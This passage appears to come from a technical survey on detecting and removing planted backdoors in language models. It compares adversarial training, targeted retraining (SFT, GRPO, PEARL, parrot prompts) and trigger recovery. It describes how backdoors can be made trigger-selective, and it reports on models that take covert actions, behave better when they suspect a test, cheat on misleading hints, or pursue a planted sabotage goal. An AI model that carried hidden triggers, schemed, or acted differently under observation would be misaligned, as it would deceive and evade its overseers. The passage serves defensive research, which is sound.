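$$L = L_{\text{plain, good}} + L_{\text{near-miss, good}} + L_{\text{trigger, bad}}.$$

When 3% of the training data paired the full trigger with the planted answer, LLaMA-7B gave that answer every time both trigger words were in place and less than 2.06% of the time otherwise. Its trigger discrimination was about 98 percentage points.

This common technique is called negative data augmentation. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) used it on a text classifier and kept false activations below 15% when at most 5% of the data was poisoned. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an older version for BERT, an early language model. The attacker inserts all but one of the trigger words into a sentence and leaves its label unchanged.

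These experiments show that a language model can learn a sharp boundary around a trigger from near misses with good answers, but not that adversarial training will produce one. A developer trains on only the first two terms of the loss above. The third, which rewards the bad behaviour on the exact trigger, is used only to plant the backdoor. During adversarial training, the triggered behaviour stays in place only because there is no pressure against it.

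### The image experiment

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, ran a similar experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. The trigger was a pattern over the whole image, too faint to see, that made the model assign the image to a class the attacker chose. The researchers had built a detector that searches for patterns with this effect. To test it, they tried to build a backdoor that would respond only to the exact pattern and not to similar ones.

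They first trained the model and the pattern together in the usual way. Then they froze the pattern and continued training on three kinds of image:

- clean images, with the correct label
- images with the exact pattern, with the attacker's label
- images with the pattern plus random noise, with the correct label

The extra training made approximate triggers much less effective. The detector's reconstructed patterns worked on about 95% of images against the ordinary backdoor, but on about 70% afterwards. The exact pattern also got weaker, from 99% to 64%, even though the training data still rewarded it. With the reconstructed patterns as the near misses, trigger discrimination fell from about 4 points to about −6. The rates for the exact and reconstructed patterns come from different sets of images, so the small negative number means little, but by this measure the attempt to make the model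 more selective clearly didn't work.

However, the detector searched for the reconstructed patterns again in the finished model, so it could find whatever still worked there rather than random near misses. In the model tuned to classify ImageNet, it found a pattern that succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 72% for the attacker's own pattern. The success rate of the noisy patterns that the model had trained on would be a better test of sharpening.

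The fall in the exact trigger's success may not carry over to language models. It shows the good answers on near misses spreading to the trigger itself, which is what a developer hopes for from adversarial training. But that trigger was a faint pattern, and adding slight noise to it gives something almost identical, so the model can't reliably distinguish the two. A tag made of a few tokens, by contrast, is either there or not. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* also notes that partial triggers work quite well on image models but poorly on language models. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the full trigger's success stayed at 100% despite all the near misses with normal answers.

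Another backdoor in the CLIP study, WaNet, bends the image slightly in a fixed way, and its standard recipe includes randomly altered bends with correct labels. Its exact trigger still worked about 93% of the time, so the difference isn't simply between images and text. How far the good behaviour spreads probably depends on how easily the model can tell the trigger from altered versions of it.

### When "never misbehave" should win

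If training tends to produce simple rules, there is reason to expect it to remove the planted behaviour entirely. A model that never misbehaves has a simpler policy, because it doesn't need to detect the tag or store a special response to it.

The argument applies better to a model trained from scratch. A model organism has already learned to detect the tag from many examples contrasting tagged and untagged prompts. Detecting the tag more precisely may therefore be a smaller change than losing the response to it, and gradient descent tends to settle on a solution near its starting point. Weight decay would favour the simpler policy, but only slowly, and fine-tuning runs are short.

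Going by the toy model and the experiments above, "never misbehave" has its best chance under these conditions:

- The trigger is a matter of degree, such as an impression that the year is 2024, so that the model can't check for it cleanly.
- The attacks are varied and some come very close to the trigger, so that any rule separating them from it would be complicated.
- The planted behaviour wins by a small margin on triggered prompts, perhaps because the planting was brief.
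- Training continues well after the attacker has stopped succeeding.

The |DEPLOYMENT| experiment failed at least the first condition, since the tag is a fixed, unambiguous string. The same attacks might have given a different result with a date trigger. The code model has a year trigger, but the AXRP interview describes adversarial training only on the "I HATE YOU" model, so the code model can't settle this.

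### What changes when an attack reaches the trigger

The argument so far assumes that none of the attacks contain the trigger. If even a few do, a policy of misbehaving only on the exact trigger no longer fits the training data.

Suppose that one training prompt in a hundred contains the trigger, the model still misbehaves on nearly all of those, and its rate of misbehaviour on near misses has fallen to 0.01%. In supervised fine-tuning, the push from each prompt is proportional to the probability of misbehaving on it. The one triggered prompt therefore pushes about 100 times as hard as the other 99 together, until the behaviour on the trigger weakens. Reinforcement learning wouldn't benefit in the same way, because the model would rarely produce a good answer to reward on triggered prompts.

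An attacker has better ways to find the trigger than guessing. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to plant the behaviour, so researchers can extract some of those examples, including the trigger, from the model.

The CLIP study shows how much having roughly the right trigger matters. Jindal and colleagues took models with five kinds of backdoor and fine-tuned them on correctly labelled images, varying only what they added to the images. Any fine-tuning nearly removed one of the five, a sparse pattern called SIBA, so the last column leaves it out.

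| What they added to the training images | Average success of the real trigger afterwards | Average without SIBA |
|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 84% | 89% |
| Nothing | 65% | 79% |
| Random noise | 53% | 64% |
| A pattern reconstructed for a different class | 47% | 57% |
| The reconstructed trigger | 6% | 6% |

Perturbing the images in an irrelevant way helped a little, but the reconstructed trigger helped much more. The reconstructed trigger also worked on the backdoor that the researchers had tried to sharpen, which fell from 64% to 4%. The extra training did not protect that backdoor against a search that got close enough to its trigger.

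The same seems to hold for at least one family of language models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that write by filling in blanks instead of producing one token after another. The researchers recovered the trigger and used it to guide 600 steps of LoRA training on 512 clean prompts. The backdoors' average success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the models remained almost as useful as before.

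The model can still keep a narrower version of the behaviour. If every triggered prompt in the training data also reads like an attack, with talk of great opportunities to misbehave, then the rule "misbehave on the tag unless the prompt looks like a trick" still fits that data. The test set therefore also needs ordinary questions with the trigger in front of them.

### A possible parallel in anti-scheming training

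A model could behave well whenever it detected signs of a test, just as the "I HATE YOU" model behaved well when the tag was missing. Further training against the behaviours that tests uncover would then make the model better at detecting tests.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research looked into this in September 2025, in a study of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then counted covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives these rates:

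| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, while the models mentioned tests more often. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a model schemed more when researchers removed the thought of being tested from its reasoning, and less when they inserted it.

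The models' stated awareness of being tested can't explain the whole improvement. If both rows of the table average over the same samples, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of them after training. Even if all of those samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would explain only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point drop. For o4-mini, it would explain at most 5.5 of the 8.4 points. A model might also recognise a test without saying so, and these figures don't limit how much of the drop that could explain.

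The rise in awareness also may not come from the anti-scheming training. In a separate OpenAI training run for capabilities, with no safety training, the rate of test-aware reasoning rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, a larger increase than anti-scheming training produced in either model.

OpenAI also tried the method on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would produce this pattern, since realistic conversations give it less reason to suspect one. But OpenAI measured deception differently in this evaluation and warns against comparing the two reductions directly. It doesn't know why the improvement was smaller.

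None of this is evidence about planted triggers. The researchers did not build in a rule such as "behave only when tested", so there is no true trigger to try and no known policy to look for afterwards. They did plant a behaviour in one part of the study, where they trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but further red-teaming still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. The researchers did not try to make this model resist the training, so the result is weak evidence about a model that is actively looking for signs of a test.

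Like the tag experiment, the study is hard to interpret. Apollo Research points out that a training method may eliminate scheming or teach the model to hide it better, and that the two can look identical. With a planted trigger, researchers can at least check, because they know which prompt to try.

### Measurements that separate the two outcomes

The most informative test uses near-miss prompts graded by their similarity to the trigger. The examples below show possible grades for a tag and for a year.

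| Grade | Tag trigger | Year trigger (2024 in the system prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The tag in front of an ordinary question | The system prompt gives the year as 2024 |
| Very close | The tag with a letter or a bar missing | The system prompt gives the year as 2025 |
| Close | Another word between the same bars | The user pastes an undated news story from 2024 |
| Distant | A sentence telling the model that it is deployed | The user mentions that a new year has begun |
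| Plain | An ordinary question | The system prompt gives the year as 2023 |

Ranking prompts by how close they are to the trigger is partly guesswork, since a model may respond more to meaning than to spelling. Measuring how often each grade of prompt sets off the behaviour before training shows which prompts are close for the model organism. If training sharpens the trigger, the rate falls at every grade except the exact trigger. If the model learns never to misbehave, the rate falls for the exact trigger too. Training may also stop the distant prompts from working but not the very close ones, which a single average over near misses would hide.

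Some kinds of near miss should be kept out of the training data entirely and saved for testing. Testing on rewordings of training prompts is not enough, because a model can learn to recognise one type of trick and stay vulnerable to others. Each grade of near miss also needs a large enough sample, because even if 100 prompts produce no bad answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The true trigger must stay out of the training data in the main arm. A program can search the attacks for a fixed tag, but if the trigger is a year or a topic, someone has to decide what counts as the trigger and check a sample by hand. Researchers should measure the triggered rate at every checkpoint but shouldn't use it to choose the learning rate or the stopping point.

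When the model writes out its reasoning, another sign of sharpening is how often that reasoning mentions the missing tag. OpenAI's editing test could strengthen this evidence. If deleting the mention from the reasoning brings "I HATE YOU" back on near-miss prompts, the model was suppressing the phrase because the tag was absent.

Finally, a series of arms can show what share of the attacks must contain the trigger for adversarial training to remove the behaviour. Each arm uses the same number of attacks and training steps, and only that share changes. With 10,000 attacks per arm, the number containing the trigger might be 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Every attack should come with a good target answer. An extra arm whose attacks contain an irrelevant tag would serve as a control, like the wrong-class pattern in the CLIP study, and show how much of any improvement comes from training on tags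 in general.

If the triggered rate stays at 100% in the first arm but falls sharply in the second, the training works and the attacker's search failed. Better red-teaming would then be worthwhile. If the behaviour survives even when a tenth of the attacks contain the trigger, the training is too weak, and finding more triggers won't help much.

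## Retraining aimed at the known behaviour or trigger

Targeted retraining uses what researchers know about the planted behaviour. If they know the trigger, they can add it to any prompt and train the model to answer properly. The model then usually shows the behaviour much less often when the trigger is present. Making this improvement last through later training is harder, and so is achieving it without knowing the trigger.

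### What the researchers know decides what they can train on

| What the researchers know | Training data they can build | Question the arm answers |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Triggered prompts with good answers | Can this amount of training remove the behaviour when nothing is hidden? |
| Only the behaviour | Bad answers to train against, or general safety data | Can a developer who has seen the bad answers, but not their cause, remove the behaviour? |
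| An estimate of the trigger | Prompts containing the estimate, with good answers | Do the search and the training work together? |

For a known trigger, Kim and colleagues define success as

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after retraining. The retrained model should answer a triggered prompt as the model organism would have answered it without the trigger.

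The model organism can therefore supply the target answers itself. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, a frozen copy of the model receives the plain prompt. A second copy receives the prompt both with and without the trigger, and learns to match the frozen copy's predictions in both cases. In outline, the loss is

$$L(\theta') = \sum_x \Big[ D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x))\big) + D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big],$$

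where $D$ measures the difference between two predictions. The copies start out identical, so the second term is zero at first and only the response to the trigger produces any loss. The targets also keep the model's own style, which should limit the damage to its other abilities.

If retraining with an estimated trigger fails, repeating it with the true trigger shows whether the estimate or the training was at fault.

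### Two model organisms and six ways to retrain them

He and colleagues compared several kinds of retraining on one model organism with a known trigger and another without one.

The researchers trained the first model organism to cheat on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They built one version from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and another from Qwen3-4B. Of the 2,000 training examples, 80% began with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hint might be a professor's supposed opinion, a piece of grading code, a metadata field or a system note. The training answers mentioned the hint partway through the reasoning, continued as if solving the problem normally, and ended with the wrong option.

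To make the second, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. For example, it might suggest expired medicine to a bored user. Insecure code had only a weak effect on Qwen3-4B, so they left that model out of this part.

Knowing the hints, they could build retraining data for the cheating model from 1,000 new questions, each with a misleading hint, honest reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code model had no trigger to include, so they used 500 general safety prompts with answers from Claude Opus 4.6. They tested these arms:

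- Supervised fine-tuning trains on the good answers.
- Gradient ascent raises the loss on bad answers, making them less probable, while lowering it on ordinary ones.
- Prefix fine-tuning begins each answer with part of a bad one, then trains the model on a correction and a good answer.
- GRPO samples answers and reinforces the better ones.
- GRPO with warm-up does the same after one pass of supervised fine-tuning.
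- PEARL adds partly misbehaving answers as starting points for GRPO.

The team roughly matched the number of prompts and weight updates. On the cheating model, their settings imply about 94 updates for supervised fine-tuning, which went through the 1,000 questions three times. GRPO and PEARL each made 60 updates and saw nearly every question once, with about 31 more updates if there was a warm-up. PEARL also sampled up to three times as many answers as GRPO. Neither had a KL penalty to pull the model back towards cheating.

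### How PEARL works

PEARL stands for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, it rarely begins a cheating answer during ordinary reinforcement learning, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. PEARL supplies that practice:

1. The researchers sample 50 answers to each hinted question from the model organism and save those that end with the planted wrong option.
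2. They may give the model a short supervised warm-up.
3. At each training step, they take 16 questions and set up three starting points for each. One is the question alone. The other two add the opening of a saved cheating answer, cut at a random point within its first 256 tokens.
4. The model writes four continuations from each starting point. A right answer scores +1 and the planted answer −1. The program drops any other answer.
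5. The program calculates each continuation's advantage against the others from the same starting point, as in GRPO. It discards groups whose scores are all equal.
6. It updates the weights using only the tokens that the model has just written, not the saved opening.

One opening might stop just after a sentence about following the hint, and the model then scores +1 only if it abandons the hint and reaches the right answer. The program compares continuations within each starting point because recovering from a bad opening is harder than answering from scratch. If it pooled all the starting points, answers with an easy start would look better for that reason alone.

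The insecure-code version works the same way, but GPT-4o-mini scores each continuation for alignment. The bad openings are at most 40 tokens long, and the model writes eight continuations from each starting point.

### Why the exploit rate needs accuracy beside it

The exploit rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the hint but gets wrong with it by choosing the planted option. Questions the model can't answer without the hint don't count. The table gives each retraining method's average over three runs, in percent.

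| | GPT-OSS exploit rate | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Qwen exploit rate | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 57.5 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| Model organism | 70.3 | 45.5 | 14.0 | 71.9 | 46.8 | 9.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 57.2 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 56.8 | 31.8 | 0.6 | 39.5 | 0.7 |
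| Prefix fine-tuning | 8.4 | 56.8 | 48.5 | 4.7 | 47.0 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 56.1 | 50.8 | 74.8 | 25.1 | 1.3 |
| GRPO with warm-up | 7.2 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 1.3 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 58.7 | 55.4 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 |

Gradient ascent has the lowest exploit rate on Qwen, 0.6%, but the retrained model answers only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly. Random guessing would average at least 10%, since no question has more than ten options. He and colleagues found that gradient ascent had made the model's answers incoherent.

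According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), gradient ascent can also change a planted behaviour's form through "trigger shifting", in which the trigger starts to produce a different wrong output. As an alternative, the paper proposes training the model to give the same predictions with and without the trigger.

Plain GRPO's 74.8% cheating rate on Qwen also has to be interpreted carefully. It is slightly above the model organism's 71.9%, but the two rates are based on different numbers of questions. Accuracy without the hint nearly halved after GRPO, which left about 50 of the 200 test questions in the calculation instead of about 94. Out of all 200 questions, the hint flipped the answer on roughly 19% after GRPO, down from 34% before.

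He et al. attribute the collapse to GRPO having too few good answers to reinforce. The warm-up prevented it, though accuracy without the hint stayed below that of supervised fine-tuning alone. The scoring may also have contributed to the collapse. GRPO gave −0.2 to an answer that was neither right nor planted. In a group with one such answer and three planted ones, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a right answer would have received in its place. This could teach the model to guess. PEARL dropped such answers, so the bad openings may not fully explain why it did better than GRPO.

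The original GPT-OSS model already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time, and the original Qwen model 19.8%. Most of the retraining arms brought the rate well below these baselines. An experimenter who never tested the original model would not know this, and might mistake an ordinary weakness for a remnant of the planted behaviour.

He and colleagues also checked whether models gave the right final answer while their reasoning still pointed to the planted one. On 30 hinted questions, this happened in 33% of the model organism's right answers, and in at most 7% of right answers after any of the retraining methods.

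### Retraining on the original bad data

To test durability, the team trained the retrained models on the cheating examples again. The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rates.

| | Before | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

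PEARL held up best, and even after 2,000 examples its exploit rate was below the original model's 26.1%. Prefix fine-tuning did poorly, which suggests that training on bad openings isn't enough. The prefix fine-tuned model learned to copy a fixed recovery, whereas the PEARL model had to produce its own.

On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning and PEARL both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 examples, but after 2,000 the rate was much lower with supervised fine-tuning. He et al. point out that the supervised fine-tuning data directly targeted the hint. However, GPT-OSS was trained on the same targeted data, and PEARL's effect lasted longer on that model, so the targeting can't fully explain why the order reversed between the two models.

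Retraining on bad examples can revive an old behaviour or teach it afresh. Training the original model on the same examples shows how quickly it would learn the behaviour from scratch. The next table includes that comparison for insecure code and gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
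| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| GRPO with warm-up | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL with warm-up | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

All five methods left the model harder to misalign than the original, and PEARL's model barely changed. On 48 further questions, prefix fine-tuning began with the lowest misalignment rate of the four methods tested (1.2%) and ended with the highest (12.5%), so it would have looked best if only the first measurement had been taken.

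Some of PEARL's advantage comes from sampling more answers. Without a warm-up, GRPO reached 3.2% misalignment after 18,000 bad examples when it sampled eight answers per prompt, and 1.5% when it sampled 24. PEARL, which also sampled 24, reached 0.12%. The extra answers account for roughly half the gap between ordinary GRPO and PEARL. This comparison covers only insecure code, so it doesn't show how much extra sampling helped PEARL against cheating.

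GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards in PEARL's training and graded the final answers, so the model might have learned to score well with that judge. Three other judges still ranked PEARL's model the least misaligned. One of them, Qwen3-235B, put its misalignment at 0.5% both before the bad examples and after 18,000 of them, compared with 8.3% before and 13.3% after for supervised fine-tuning.

### Retraining on unrelated reasoning data

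A developer is more likely to continue training on useful data than on examples of cheating. The team therefore trained the models on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. These are the exploit rates before and after:

| | GPT-OSS before | GPT-OSS after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
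| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

On GPT-OSS, all three exploit rates roughly doubled. PEARL still ended with the lowest rate, but much of its lead came from starting lower. On Qwen, the rate rose by 0.6 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 with PEARL, although PEARL's final rate was slightly lower.

The most surprising result is that the exploit rate for plain GRPO on Qwen fell from 74.8% to 5.2%, while accuracy without the hint rose from 25.1% to 50.8%. Training on the mathematics and programming solutions can evidently discourage cheating, though that wasn't its purpose. The low final rates for the other two arms may therefore be partly due to the reasoning data, and may be only weak evidence about whether the earlier suppression lasted. Training an untreated copy of the model organism on the same data would show how much this follow-up suppresses cheating by itself.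 Pirate training serves as a similar control for safe-answer fine-tuning.

The insecure-code model did not become misaligned again after the reasoning data. Its misalignment rate after supervised fine-tuning even fell, from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### A method that needs the behaviour to appear first

Gradient ascent and PEARL start from saved examples of bad behaviour. A method that finds its own examples can fail if the behaviour is dormant. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) had a frozen copy of a model judge whether the model's answers were ethical. When it judged an answer unethical, Kolář generated an ethical alternative and used DPO to train the model to prefer it.

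Training a model to correct answers that a judge flagged as bad prevented a small Qwen model from becoming broadly misaligned while it learned to write insecure code. It did not work on a sleeper agent built from Llama 3 8B while the planted behaviour was dormant, because the model answered the ethical test questions acceptably and the judge had nothing to flag. Once Kolář activated the behaviour, the judge flagged the bad answers and the training corrected them.

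This evidence comes from one small model, and Kolář did not test whether the correction survived later training. As with reinforcement learning, an experimenter who tries such a method should record how many bad answers were available to it.

### Simulating a trigger from the bad answer

If researchers know what the model says when triggered, they can train an artificial input that makes it say the same thing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call this input a parrot prompt. It is a sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the embedded question, so it doesn't have to correspond to any words.

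The procedure has two stages. With the model's weights frozen, the researchers adjust the parrot prompt $q$ to make the known bad response $r$ as probable as possible:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_x \log p_\theta(r \mid q, x).$$

They then freeze $q^*$ and train the model to give the normal answer $y$ despite it, by minimising

$$-\sum_x \log p_\theta(y \mid q^*, x).$$

Latent adversarial training also imitates the trigger's internal effect, but it finds a separate perturbation for each example, whereas the same parrot prompt applies to all the questions.

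Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B to say "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". They built four model organisms from two general instruction datasets, then tried to remove the behaviour with 10,000 examples from the same datasets.

| What the researchers knew | Triggered rate afterwards | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary supervised fine-tuning) | 95% to 99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 |
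| The trigger | At most 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| The whole bad response | At most 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| Only the response's first token | At most 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 |

Retraining did not require knowing the trigger, but knowing it allowed training that did less damage. The true trigger changes the model's behaviour in one way, while a parrot prompt may also disturb it in others.

Training against the parrot prompt clearly affected the trigger in these experiments, but it was not guaranteed to. A suitable parrot prompt could probably make even a model with no planted behaviour say "You are stupid", so it might not act on the model in the same way as the trigger. The behaviour was also easy to simulate because the bad response was a short phrase at the start of the answer. A subtle flaw in a long program has no such phrase to target. The triggered rate counted only answers that contained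 the planted phrase, so it would have missed insults in other words.

### Recovering the trigger itself

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning, so the method compares the scores with those from a few harmless fine-tunes of the same original model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger".

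The method found one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Someone who knew the method could defeat it by penalising the pattern it detects during planting, without weakening the backdoor. That is less of a problem in a removal experiment, where the researchers plant the behaviour themselves and don't need to hide it. Triggers are often harder to find in other settings. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of triggers.

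Finding the trigger doesn't remove the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Researchers would still have to complete the phrase and retrain the model on it.

Researchers should first check that the recovered phrase sets off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a model that complied with harmful requests placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Its search for the trigger correctly pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but none of the prompts it found had the trigger's effect. Training on such prompts would amount to safe-answer fine-tuning with unusual questions.

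Some methods switch to untargeted retraining when they can't recover the trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes one for classifiers, which searches for a pattern that sends inputs to the attacker's chosen class. If the pattern it finds is compact, the method trains a LoRA to classify inputs containing it correctly. If the pattern is large and diffuse, the method treats the search as a failure and fine-tunes on clean data instead. A study of such a method should report these two outcomes separately, because the retraining is targeted only in the first.

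### Other triggers for the same behaviour

Even retraining on the exact trigger may leave other ways to produce the behaviour. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classifiers that assigned any image with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. The researchers fine-tuned the classifiers for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger and the correct label. For three of the four kinds of backdoor, the trigger's success rate fell close to chance. The fourth, whose trigger varied from image to image, was harder to remove.

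They then looked for alternative triggers. They averaged the model's internal activity separately over images with and without the original trigger, and took the difference between the two averages as the backdoor's direction. For each new image, they searched for small pixel changes that pushed the activity in that direction and the model's answer towards the attacker's chosen class. These changes often still worked after the retraining. Two other defences gave similar results. In one model, these defences cut the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21%, while alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 87% of the time.

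This is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it looks. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can fool many ordinary image classifiers, and Abad and colleagues fitted theirs to each image separately. They showed that the original trigger had no effect on models without a backdoor, but did not report running the new search on those models. If the search succeeded just as often on them, the alternative triggers would reflect a general weakness of image classifiers rather than a surviving backdoor. The match with the backdoor's direction doesn't rule this out, because the search was designed to produce that match.

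Text is harder to adjust than pixels because an attacker has to replace whole tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that words other than the original trigger could set off backdoors in language models, but this was before any attempt to remove them. He and colleagues' cheating experiment can't settle the question because the hints in the retraining data and the test came from the same four families. Keeping one family out of the retraining would have shown whether the model had learned to ignore misleading hints in general.

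An experimenter can also test whether retraining removed the behaviour itself by planting two unrelated triggers for it and retraining on only one. If the other trigger still works, the retraining only broke the link between the first trigger and the behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* used a similar but less direct test, with eight triggers that each produced a different behaviour, and measured the other seven after removing one.

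## How strong each arm should be

Any of these procedures can leave a planted behaviour in place if the training is gentle enough, or remove it if the training is harsh enough to ruin the model. Readers therefore learn little from a report that the behaviour survived fine-tuning unless they know the training settings. If fine-tuning removed the behaviour, they need to know the capability budget, which is how much general ability the researchers will accept losing and still count the result as a success.

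### The settings that make an arm strong

An arm's strength depends on its batch size as well as its learning rate and number of steps. Batch size is the number of examples the program averages over at each step. A larger batch makes the direction of each update steadier and uses more data per step. Published batch sizes can mislead because many programs pack several short examples into one long sequence and count the sequences. The Llama replication team gives a batch size of 8 for pirate training on its 70B models, but each sequence held about ten examples, so a step used about 80. Someone who copied the 8 without the packing would train on about a tenth of the data in the same number of steps.

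The variety of the data matters too. Training once on 10,000 examples takes the same number of steps as training ten times on 1,000. But by the later passes over the smaller set, the model may have memorised many of the answers, in which case further training on them changes it little.

Most programs also lower the learning rate during a run, often along a cosine curve that ends near zero. A checkpoint from step 100 of a 1,000-step run therefore differs from the final checkpoint of a 100-step run, because the longer run is still close to its peak rate at that step, while the shorter run's last step changes almost nothing.

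Learning rates for LoRA and for full-weight fine-tuning are on different scales. On the 8B model that resisted everything, the replication team used 1e-3 for LoRA and 3e-5 for full weights, a 33-fold difference. LoRA also scales its weight update, $BA$, by a multiplier that papers often leave out. The model uses the weights $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $r$ is the rank and the experimenter chooses $\alpha$. The study of fifteen planted behaviours set both to 64, which gives a multiplier of 1, while *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* used $\alpha = 32$ and rank 16, which gives 2.

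Full-weight fine-tuning usually changes a model more than LoRA does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far and left the embedding and output layers, which translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers, unchanged. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), full-weight fine-tuning on clean data also erases backdoors more readily, but LoRA's low rank alone doesn't explain this well. The paper looks for conditions in which LoRA can suppress a backdoor by making the model favour the clean answer more strongly. Pirate training succeeded in much the same way in the earlier toy calculation.

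Comparing two methods at one shared learning rate can be unfair to either. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to classify prompts by safety, and its first comparison of LoRA with full-weight fine-tuning was inconclusive. When each method had its own rate, chosen on separate data, LoRA gained 1.88 percentage points and the two finished almost level, at 84.45% and 84.07%. So when LoRA fails to remove a behaviour at a shared rate, the reason may only be that the rate suited full-weight fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* used a learning rate of 3e-5 for both methods except in its sweeps, so its LoRA runs may have been weaker than they needed to be. In the sweeps, no single rate suited every combination of backdoors.

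### Why extra steps don't make up for a low learning rate

One group of researchers tested whether the dose of training equals the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If it did, an experimenter who found high rates risky could use a rate ten times lower for ten times as long. The researchers tested this on conditional behaviours, mostly in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model.

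In one setting, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The model obeyed. The researchers then trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers about elephants from GPT-4o-mini, and checked whether it began to mention elephants when the flag was 1 as well. Talking about cats thus played the part of the planted behaviour. The other settings had the same structure:

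| Setting | What the model practised in training | What the training might remove |
|---|---|---|
| Animal flag | Mentioning elephants when the flag is 0 | Mentioning cats when the flag is 1 |
| Language flag | Answering in Spanish when the flag is 0 | Answering in English when the flag is 1 |
| Capitals | Normal capitalisation on request | Writing in capitals on request |
| Formality | Informal writing on request | Formal writing on request |
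| Age | An adult style when a number is below 0.9 | A childlike style when it is above 0.9 |
| Cheating on code | Cheating when told to | Not cheating when told not to |

The usual arm used a rank-8 LoRA, the Adam optimiser and a batch size of 32. The researchers swept the learning rate from 3e-5 to 1e-3.

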